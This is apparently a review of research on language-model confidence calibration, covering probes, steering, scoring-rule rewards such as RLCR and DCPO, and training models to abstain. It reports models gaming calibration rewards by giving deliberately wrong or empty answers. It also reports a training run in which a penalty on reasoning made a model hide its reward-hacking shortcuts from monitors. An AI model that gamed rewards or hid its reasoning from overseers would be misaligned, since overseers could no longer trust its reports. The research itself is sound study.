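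Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting chains off at 95% of their length and asking for the model's current answer. This didn't work on SuperGPQA-hard, a set of difficult expert questions. Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an answer by then, and the probability of its eventual answer had an AUROC of about 0.52, compared with 0.58 when the chain was complete. Cutting the chain too early therefore misses the model's conclusion, although a probability measured too late mostly reflects that conclusion rather than the evidence for it.

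Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and question set with usable probabilities. So when a reasoning model's stated confidence differs from its token probability, the stated confidence isn't necessarily the less accurate of the two.

The two accounts are correspondingly harder to separate here. After Kumaran removed the parts of stated confidence that token probability and correctness could predict, what remained kept a median of 87% of the original power to predict the decision. But neither token probability nor correctness captures how likely the answer seemed to the model, so a mistaken estimate of correctness would also have survived this removal. The value of $\Delta$ doesn't depend on token probability, so that finding stands. Agreement among fresh chains of thought would be a better reference.

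### What the activations predict

Kumaran also recorded the activations of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B at the token just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. He trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, and the other predicted whether its answer was right.

| Probe reads | Decision (AUROC) | Correctness (AUROC) |
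|---|---|---|
| End of the question, before the options and answer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

After the model answered, but before it was asked whether to abstain, its state almost determined its decision. The 2,000 trials formed two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

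Stated confidence in both formats, combined with token probability, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained more information about what the model would do than it reported. But the combination predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. So on these questions, the probe found no extra information about the model's errors that its reports could have left out.

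To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence and removed the part shared with token probability. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a larger effect in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they steered it in one direction and 7.0% when they steered it in the other, compared with 28.2% without steering. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability shifting from the option to abstain towards the real answers. However, they built the steering direction by contrasting questions on which the model strongly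 preferred a real answer to abstaining with questions on which it barely did. A direction defined partly by a preference for answering over abstaining should reduce abstention, so some of the effect follows from how they built it.

Their results also show that this internal confidence had little to do with whether the model was right. As the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it had mostly declined the questions it would have gotten wrong, its accuracy would have been much higher when it answered only a third of them.

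### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models register much more about their accuracy than they report. They studied three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each question, they measured the share of 50 attempts that a model got right, and trained a probe to predict that share from the model's activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it only had to rate its chances of being right.

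The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but the process that writes its stated confidence fails to use it. They call this a readout failure. They then used the first probe's estimate to decide how far to push the activations along a direction for stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this lowered Mistral-7B's expected calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.0 to 10.7.

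Perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals. North and east are at right angles, but in a country that stretches from southwest to northeast, towns further north also tend to be further east. The poor calibration of the stated figures is better evidence of a gap between stated and internal confidence than the angle between the probes is.

It is also unclear how much the model itself registers. The probe learned from thousands of results showing where the model succeeds and fails. Suppose the activations encode only that a problem is about combinatorics, and the model usually fails at combinatorics. The probe can learn to predict failure from the topic, even if nothing in the model links combinatorics to failure. A successful probe therefore shows that someone with the results can extract a forecast from the activations, but not that the model had already made one.

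Miao and Ungar's claim most relevant to deliberation is an effect they call reasoning contamination. When the model had to both rate its confidence and solve the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned (a cosine of up to +0.26) to strongly opposed (down to −0.63). But the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the result shows that being asked to solve a problem changes how a model represents its confidence, so it isn't evidence about the effect of a finished chain of thought.

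Results from other probes differ on how much models register. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a probe on Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. The gap was much narrower in Kumaran's larger Gemma model, where the probe reached only 0.66. The trivia questions were open, while Kumaran's came with deliberately plausible wrong options, which may leave fewer internal signs of an error. Yona and colleagues point out that truthfulness probes also tend to generalize poorly, and they doubt that any single internal signal of truth covers all the rare facts a model might be asked about.

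Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two three-billion-parameter models rate their confidence in their own confidently wrong answers, and then in the right answers to the same questions. They concentrated on cases where the model rated the right answer much lower than its own wrong one. In these cases, the model was not concealing a correct judgment.

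A small set of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that preference. When the researchers replaced the output of ten components in the Llama model with a fixed average, its expected calibration error (ECE) on rare facts fell from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that was right a fifth of the time and always wrote "20%" would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so these figures alone don't show that the new numbers were informative. A milder adjustment gave a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, which suggests that the stronger one removed some useful differences between answers.

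### The same doubt as a word, a refusal and a number

A readout failure would be easier to recognize if a model expressed doubt in one format but not in another. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this with short stories. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. A model asked whether the pencil is in the blue box should express doubt, because it could still be in the red one. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should be certain.

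With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B could express doubt through words such as "might", by answering "I don't know", or with a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the 300 stories that left the answer open, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a score. Its scores therefore usually failed to reflect the uncertainty it expressed when completing a sentence.

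The researchers then identified 20 internal features that made the model more likely to use "might" and "could". Suppressing these features on stories the model had handled correctly reduced how often it expressed doubt in words from 99% to zero. Amplifying them where it had made errors had very different effects in the three formats.

| Format | Errors | Corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
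| Words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Number | 241 | 1 |

Amplifying the features clearly changed the model's wording and somewhat changed its refusals, but hardly changed the scores it gave. On the numerical errors, the model already gave the score 5 a probability of 0.95 on average, and the amplification was too weak to change that.

This is some of the most direct evidence for a readout failure, but part of the difference may come from how the question was worded. In the numerical format, the model scored its confidence in "the answer" without stating an answer. A reader could reasonably write 5 because they are fully confident that the answer is "it's impossible to tell." Asking for the probability that the pencil is in the blue box would have removed the ambiguity. The study also doesn't show whether the difference remains when the model thinks before reporting its confidence.

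### Dishonesty or a failed readout

People disagree about what to call a model that writes "95%" when something inside it indicates doubt. Yona and colleagues use "honesty" to mean that a model accurately represents its own state, so by that definition the mismatch is a failure of honesty whatever caused it. This definition is practical because it doesn't require anyone to find an intention in the model, and the number misleads readers equally whether or not it has one.

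In ordinary usage, however, dishonesty involves more than a mismatch between what someone says and their internal state. Someone can sincerely deny being nervous while their hands shake, if the signs an observer could measure don't inform what they say. On this reading, a probe can detect a model's likely errors from internal states that don't inform its stated confidence, and the model's report is inaccurate without being a lie. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) fits this view. Calibration training mainly changed how Llama-3-8B's later layers turned existing internal states into stated confidence, and the model's errors moved from high confidence ratings to low ones.

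Calling a model's stated confidence dishonest would require evidence that the model uses its doubt elsewhere and that its report departs from that doubt because training rewarded the departure. Mazzaccara and colleagues come close to showing the first, since doubt shaped the model's words but was missing from its scores. Leng and colleagues found that reward models preferred high confidence scores whether the reply was good or bad, which could reward such a departure. None of these studies found both in the same model. Rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to state one number rather than another, so a mismatch that appears after that training alone is more likely to be a failure to convert internal doubt into a number than dishonesty.

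Kumaran's results are also evidence against deception, because the models tended to withhold answers they had rated low in confidence and show those they had rated high. A person who claimed to be sure of an answer but privately doubted it would have a reason to withhold it when given the chance. When the models were confidently wrong, they usually seem to have been mistaken about the answer rather than insincere about their confidence.

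Yona and colleagues mention that models trained to confess their misbehavior learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. One would expect this if a model registers that it is breaking a rule but not that a claim is false, because training can only make a report match a signal that exists in the model.

### When training penalizes what a model writes

Training could still teach a model to leave out something it does register. The clearest recent example concerns reward hacking rather than confidence. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini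 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and not part of any released model.

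If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the ones the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the ones it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut or using other words for it. Either way, someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

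This run is only an analogy, because Google didn't measure confidence in it. A penalty on hedging might likewise remove "maybe" and "I'm not sure" from a chain of thought without removing the uncertainty. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, deleting the hedges from finished chains raised stated confidence, but a model that learned to omit them might adjust its final confidence number in some other way.

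### What readers infer

A faithful report can still mislead if readers take its wording to mean a different level of confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the confidence people associate with hedging words doesn't match the confidence models have when using them. Hedges were still better calibrated than stated numbers, which fits the results from the pencil stories. Token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but users can't see them. Calibration was consistently best in English, so readers in other languages get less reliable signals.

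Readers also respond to cues other than stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised users' trust in a model's answers. An explanation written for a user isn't the same as a chain of thought, but if people respond to the length of a visible chain in the same way, they would put the most trust in a reasoning model's least reliable answers, because those tend to come with the longest chains. This would happen even if the model reported its confidence honestly.

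## Rewarding calibrated confidence with scoring rules

Training that rewards only correct answers never scores the confidence a model states. The most direct remedy is to have the model state its confidence during training and base part of the reward on how well that confidence matches the outcome. However, some plausible scoring formulas reward exaggeration, and others reward wrong answers.

### Why the gap has to be squared

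A scoring rule $S(q, a)$ assigns a penalty to a stated confidence $q$ once the outcome $a$ is known (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The simplest penalty is the gap between the two, $|q - a|$. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Writing "60%" gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while writing "100%" gives 0.40, so this rule rewards exaggeration. If we square the gap, the average penalty is 0.24 for "60%" and 0.40 for "100%", so the honest confidence gets the lower penalty.

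A rule is proper if the honest number always does at least as well as any other. For an answer with success chance $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(p, a) \le \mathbb{E}\,S(q, a) \quad \text{for every } q,$$

and it is strictly proper if no other number does equally well. The squared gap, which is the Brier score for a single answer, is strictly proper.

Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

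$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. The expected reward is

$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The last form shows that the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should still choose the more likely answer. With honest reporting, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honestly reported answer that has some chance of being correct.

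An answer is right or wrong as soon as the model has written it. Damani and colleagues note that $p$ describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computation. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones can do no better than report its average accuracy every time.

The reward is higher when a model's stated confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Writing "100%" after every answer earns an average reward of 0.20. Writing "60%" after every answer earns 0.36, and writing "90%" after the first half and "30%" after the second earns 0.45. In this example, lowering confidence equally on all answers adds 0.16 to the reward, and separating the two groups adds another 0.09. Lowering confidence equally is also easier,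 because the model doesn't have to distinguish between individual answers.

Under this formula, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence $q$. When the model reports 10% confidence, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. The best policy is unaffected, but the model has less incentive to improve on questions it finds hard. This could be one reason some later studies report that RLCR reduces accuracy.

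### How the logarithmic score rewards wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Combined with a reward of 1 for correctness, an honest report then has the expected reward

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

If a model reports 50% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence gets a higher reward, 0 + ln 1 = 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only if its chance of being correct is above about 65%.

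A larger reward for correct answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a reward of $\lambda$ for a right answer, the expected reward still falls as $p$ rises when $p$ is below $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, which is 27% for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.7% for $\lambda = 5$. The Brier score avoids this because its penalties can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a model becomes more certain of a false answer. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties can be combined safely with a large enough reward for correctness.

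They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw between zero and five past draws from five options with hidden probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the Brier score, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to answer "−1", which was not one of the options, with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct.

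A flaw in the reward does harm only if the model happens to find it during training. The prompt in this game made that easy by offering "−1" as an option when the model was unsure. On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward did no comparable damage. The model got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier reward, and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

### Scoring the confidence but not the answer

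Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained models with the logarithmic score and no reward for correctness. In theory this makes the problem worse, because the best possible score goes to any answer the model is certain about, including one it knows is wrong. They limit confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 when computing the score, so the worst penalty is about −6.9 instead of minus infinity. The incentive to answer wrongly on purpose remains, because an answer given with an honest 50% confidence scores −0.69, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores almost 0.

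Another method avoids the problem by having the model write its answer first, then treating that answer as a fixed part of the input. Only the tokens of the confidence number, from 0 to 10, count as the model's action, so the training never rewards it for changing the answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training.

The model's stated confidence improved, with ECE falling from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.86. Agreement among ten runs and a probe trained on the model's activations each had an AUROC of 0.82. On these trivia questions, the model learned to state informative confidence while writing only an answer and a number, with no chain of thought.

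Some of the improvement carried over to tests the model hadn't been trained on. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. All the models in the study had between three and nine billion parameters.

Damani and colleagues tried the same idea on a reasoning model, using the Brier score. They started from the model they had trained only for correctness and again gave no reward for correctness. When the calibration reward applied to everything the model wrote, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When the reward applied only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, so the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall. But AUROC was only 0.53, which means its confidence hardly distinguished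 right answers from wrong ones.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They altered the questions so that a third contained all the necessary evidence, a third lacked one of the two key paragraphs and a third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares this model with one trained only for correctness, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. The unfamiliar tasks are six sets of questions on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

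| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, well within the margin of error. It also did slightly better than the separate judge, which requires running two large models.

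The model's stated confidence became more informative, but by less than the drop in ECE suggests. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and always wrote "62%" would score 0.24. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering the stated confidence overall. An AUROC of 0.69 is far better than 0.50, but it is at the low end of what other methods achieve on factual questions.

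The altered training questions may have helped, since a missing paragraph is a detectable reason for doubt. In one example, the RLCR model was asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the paragraphs provided only listed his films. It answered "French", noted that the text had no direct information, and gave a confidence of 40%. The correctness-only model answered "American". On a test set altered in the same way, RLCR's AUROC was 0.80.

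The average for the unfamiliar tasks combines very different results. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.06 on TriviaQA and from 0.88 to 0.34 on SimpleQA, but rose from 0.09 to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. Both models got about 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so a model that is always certain looks well calibrated there. Damani and colleagues rightly call this a coincidence, and RLCR had the better AUROC (0.73 against 0.50). But the RLCR model was badly underconfident. With 91% accuracy and an ECE of 0.30, its average confidence must have been about 61%. The same calculation gives about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right only 12% of the time. Its average confidence was higher on the test where it was more accurate, but only by 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79.

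On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, with accuracy almost unchanged. The separate judge did better here, with the same ECE as RLCR and an AUROC of 0.78.

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an announcement from MIT's computer science department (EECS), reports calibration error reductions of "up to 90 percent". That figure matches the result on HotpotQA, but on the unfamiliar tasks the error fell by only a little more than half.

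### Is it enough to think about uncertainty?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to leave out the analysis and compared it with the correctness-only model, which they had also tested with and without an analysis.

| | Tokens per answer | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE |
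|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, no analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only, with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Thinking about uncertainty did little to improve this model's calibration. The analysis more than doubled the length of the correctness-only model's output but lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by only 0.03. The calibration reward lowered ECE by 0.28 without any analysis. A model can evidently list reasons for doubt and still state a confidence close to 100% if it hasn't been trained to base its confidence on those reasons.

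The Brier scores suggest that the analysis still matters. The RLCR model scored 0.21 with its analysis and 0.23 without it, which is barely better than the 0.24 from giving every answer the same confidence. These figures are rounded, and the researchers don't report AUROC for this comparison, but it looks as if the reward mainly corrected the overall level of confidence, while the analysis produced much of the variation in confidence between answers.

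The comparison is limited because the researchers added or removed the analysis only at test time. The RLCR model had written an analysis for every answer during training, and may have learned from doing so even if it later skipped the analysis. Training a model with the calibration reward but without the analysis from the start would show whether it needs to write analyses during training.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Yoon and colleagues, who greatly improved the calibration of ordinary models just by showing them examples of slow thinking. But those models explored alternatives before settling on an answer, whereas in RLCR's format the analysis comes after the model has committed to one. Looking for the right answer may be a very different kind of deliberation from criticizing an answer already given.

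Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains real information. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using either the correctness-only model's output or the RLCR model's output with the confidence number removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR output, which contained the analysis, but at 7 billion there was little difference. A large enough classifier can apparently find signs of an error in the solution itself, so the analysis may mostly make explicit what the solution already shows.

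### Contradictory answers and a costly warm-up

If a model gives different answers to the same question over several runs, only one can be right, so its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. But a model might give 1958 a confidence of 70% in one run and 1961 a confidence of 60% in the next, and each number would look reasonable to someone who saw only that run. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums were close to 100%. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, though not as high as the correctness-only model's. The reward scores each answer separately, so training doesn't directly compare the model's confidence in different answers.

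On mathematics, the model's comments on its own uncertainty stayed generic, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write critiques of 500 solutions and trained the model to imitate them before starting RLCR. This supervised warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a mathematics problem. The researchers discovered this by reading its output, having first suspected that it had lost knowledge. Adding a warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so about six of the seven lost points came from this formatting habit. The habit is easier to fix than lost knowledge, but a user who didn't know about it would have received wrong answers.

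### When a model uses only a few numbers

A reward can only reinforce behavior that a model already shows some of the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three recent open models before any calibration training. All three mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, even when their answers were wrong, and they stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

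Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR on mathematics lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC, and the model still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the model chooses among confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_i$, that value $c_i$ has an expected reward $u_i$, and that the average reward is $J$. If each value has its own adjustable score $\eta_i$, training changes that score in proportion to

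$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Because of the factor $\pi_i$, a value the model rarely uses gets little reinforcement, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes either "95%" or "60%". The push towards "60%" is about 25 times as strong when the model writes it half the time as when it writes it 1% of the time. In a real network the values share weights, so learning about "65%" could also make "60%" more likely, and the effect of rarity may be weaker than the formula implies.

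Damani and colleagues' results show that RLCR doesn't always lead to this. After training on HotpotQA, their Qwen2.5-7B model used the whole confidence range, with many answers between 40% and 80%. But when they trained Qwen3-8B the same way, ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23 and AUROC reached only 0.58. The starting model therefore seems to matter a good deal.

The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues describe keeps the division by the standard deviation. This step made predictions extreme in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, and Damani and colleagues left it out. If Wang and colleagues used it in their RLCR runs, it may also have caused some of the clustering that they attribute to the starting model.

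To fix this, they add a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each question 50 times and give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practices the whole range. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all the examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones. This stage improved calibration and discrimination with five different reinforcement learning methods at comparable accuracy, so a supervised warm-up need not reduce accuracy as much as the one Damani and colleagues tried.

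### Paying for "I don't know"

Training can also reward a model for declining to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 10, when it is above 91%. Setting the penalty to zero is the same as training on correctness alone.

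Merely telling a model about the penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues described penalties of up to 100 points to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and none of them declined to answer any of a set of medical questions. Facing a penalty of 5 on a word problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. The penalty had more effect on some models when the questions were harder. On GPQA, GPT-4o declined 4.9% of the time without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

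Training worked much better. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 1 declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, and its share of wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. When trained with a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

In theory, RLCR makes this training unnecessary. If a model's stated confidence is calibrated, a user can ignore every answer with confidence below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and get the same decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems by comparing one RLCR model at different cutoffs with a separate model trained for each penalty.

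| Penalty | Cutoff | RLCR: right / wrong / withheld | Trained to decline: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 |

The models trained to decline did better at every penalty above zero, especially at the highest. The table also shows that the RLCR model used few distinct confidence values. Raising the cutoff from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence in that range. Raising it from 83% to 91% removed 41% of all answers.

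About 92% of the answers in that group were right, so giving them would have gained slightly more points than it lost, even with a penalty of 10. A user who had checked the model's record and kept the cutoff at 83% would have scored 23 points per hundred questions instead of 17. The model trained to decline scored 35. The coarse and slightly low confidence numbers therefore explain about a third of the gap. The rest must come from differences in the models' answers or in how well the models separate right answers from wrong ones.

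Damani and colleagues made the opposite comparison. They trained a model to decline, using rewards equivalent to a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR. The model had only needed to learn whether its chance of success was above 50%, and it had not been trained to state a number. Each group found that its own method did better on the task it was designed for.

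The main difference for users is that a percentage lets them choose their own cutoff. A doctor and a student can apply different standards to the same answer, whereas a model that declines to answer has one standard built in. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its rate of declining rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

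Models also say "I don't know" for different reasons. In 59% of the 44 logic-puzzle refusals that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the models cited effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and in 14% they described a contradiction or another dead end. The prompt had told the models to decline if they couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens. The model with a penalty of 10 declined 71.9% of the time on one puzzle that the model without a penalty always solved. In one of those attempts, it made the same first deductions as the successful solution and then gave up. It had decided to stop deliberating, and its refusal gave the user little idea of how likely it was to succeed if it continued.

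## Training confidence separately from the answer

RLCR gives each response a single reward, so every token gets the same advantage, from the first step of the reasoning to the final confidence percentage. If a right answer comes with a poorly chosen percentage, the reward doesn't show which part was at fault. Several methods from 2026 therefore train the confidence separately, through its own reward, an earlier training stage or a different output.

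### Two rewards for two parts of a response

Ma and colleagues call their method decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this eight times per question. The reasoning and answer in response $i$ earn $a_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence $q_i$ earns a separate reward for being close to a target $t_i$:

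$$t_i = \lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a_i, \qquad r_i = -\,|q_i - t_i|$$

Here $\bar a$ is the share of the eight answers that are right, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. GRPO's usual formula then computes a separate advantage from each of the two rewards. A mask applies the advantage from $a_i$ only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the advantage from $r_i$ only to the confidence tokens.

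The target mixes the single outcome with the group's success rate because each has a weakness. A single outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success. The group's success rate is less noisy, but it gives right and wrong answers to a question the same target. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the ECE was 0.138 with only the single outcome, 0.209 with only the group rate and 0.128 with the mixture.

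DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and its target, which brings back some of the exaggeration that squaring the gap prevents. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right and it can't tell which. The targets are then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Writing "60%" leaves an average gap of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, while writing "80%" leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the target were the single outcome alone, the best report would be 100%. The mixture reduces the exaggeration, but the model still earns more reward by overstating its confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest average confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute gap isn't one.

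Results from Fan and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They used DCPO as a baseline to train Qwen3-8B on programming, and the trained model's ECE and Brier score differed by at most 0.001 on each of the four programming tests. The two scores are equal when a model states only 0% or 100% confidence, so this model probably stated little else. The unsquared gap may not be the only cause, because DCPO also divides by the standard deviation, which made predictions extreme in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

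### Does a single reward cost accuracy?

The main argument for separate rewards is that they protect accuracy. On AIME 2024, Ma and colleagues report accuracy of 40.0% for correctness-only GRPO, 32.8% for RLCR and 41.6% for DCPO, which separates the rewards. Damani and colleagues, who developed RLCR, had found that it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and hardly at all on mathematics.

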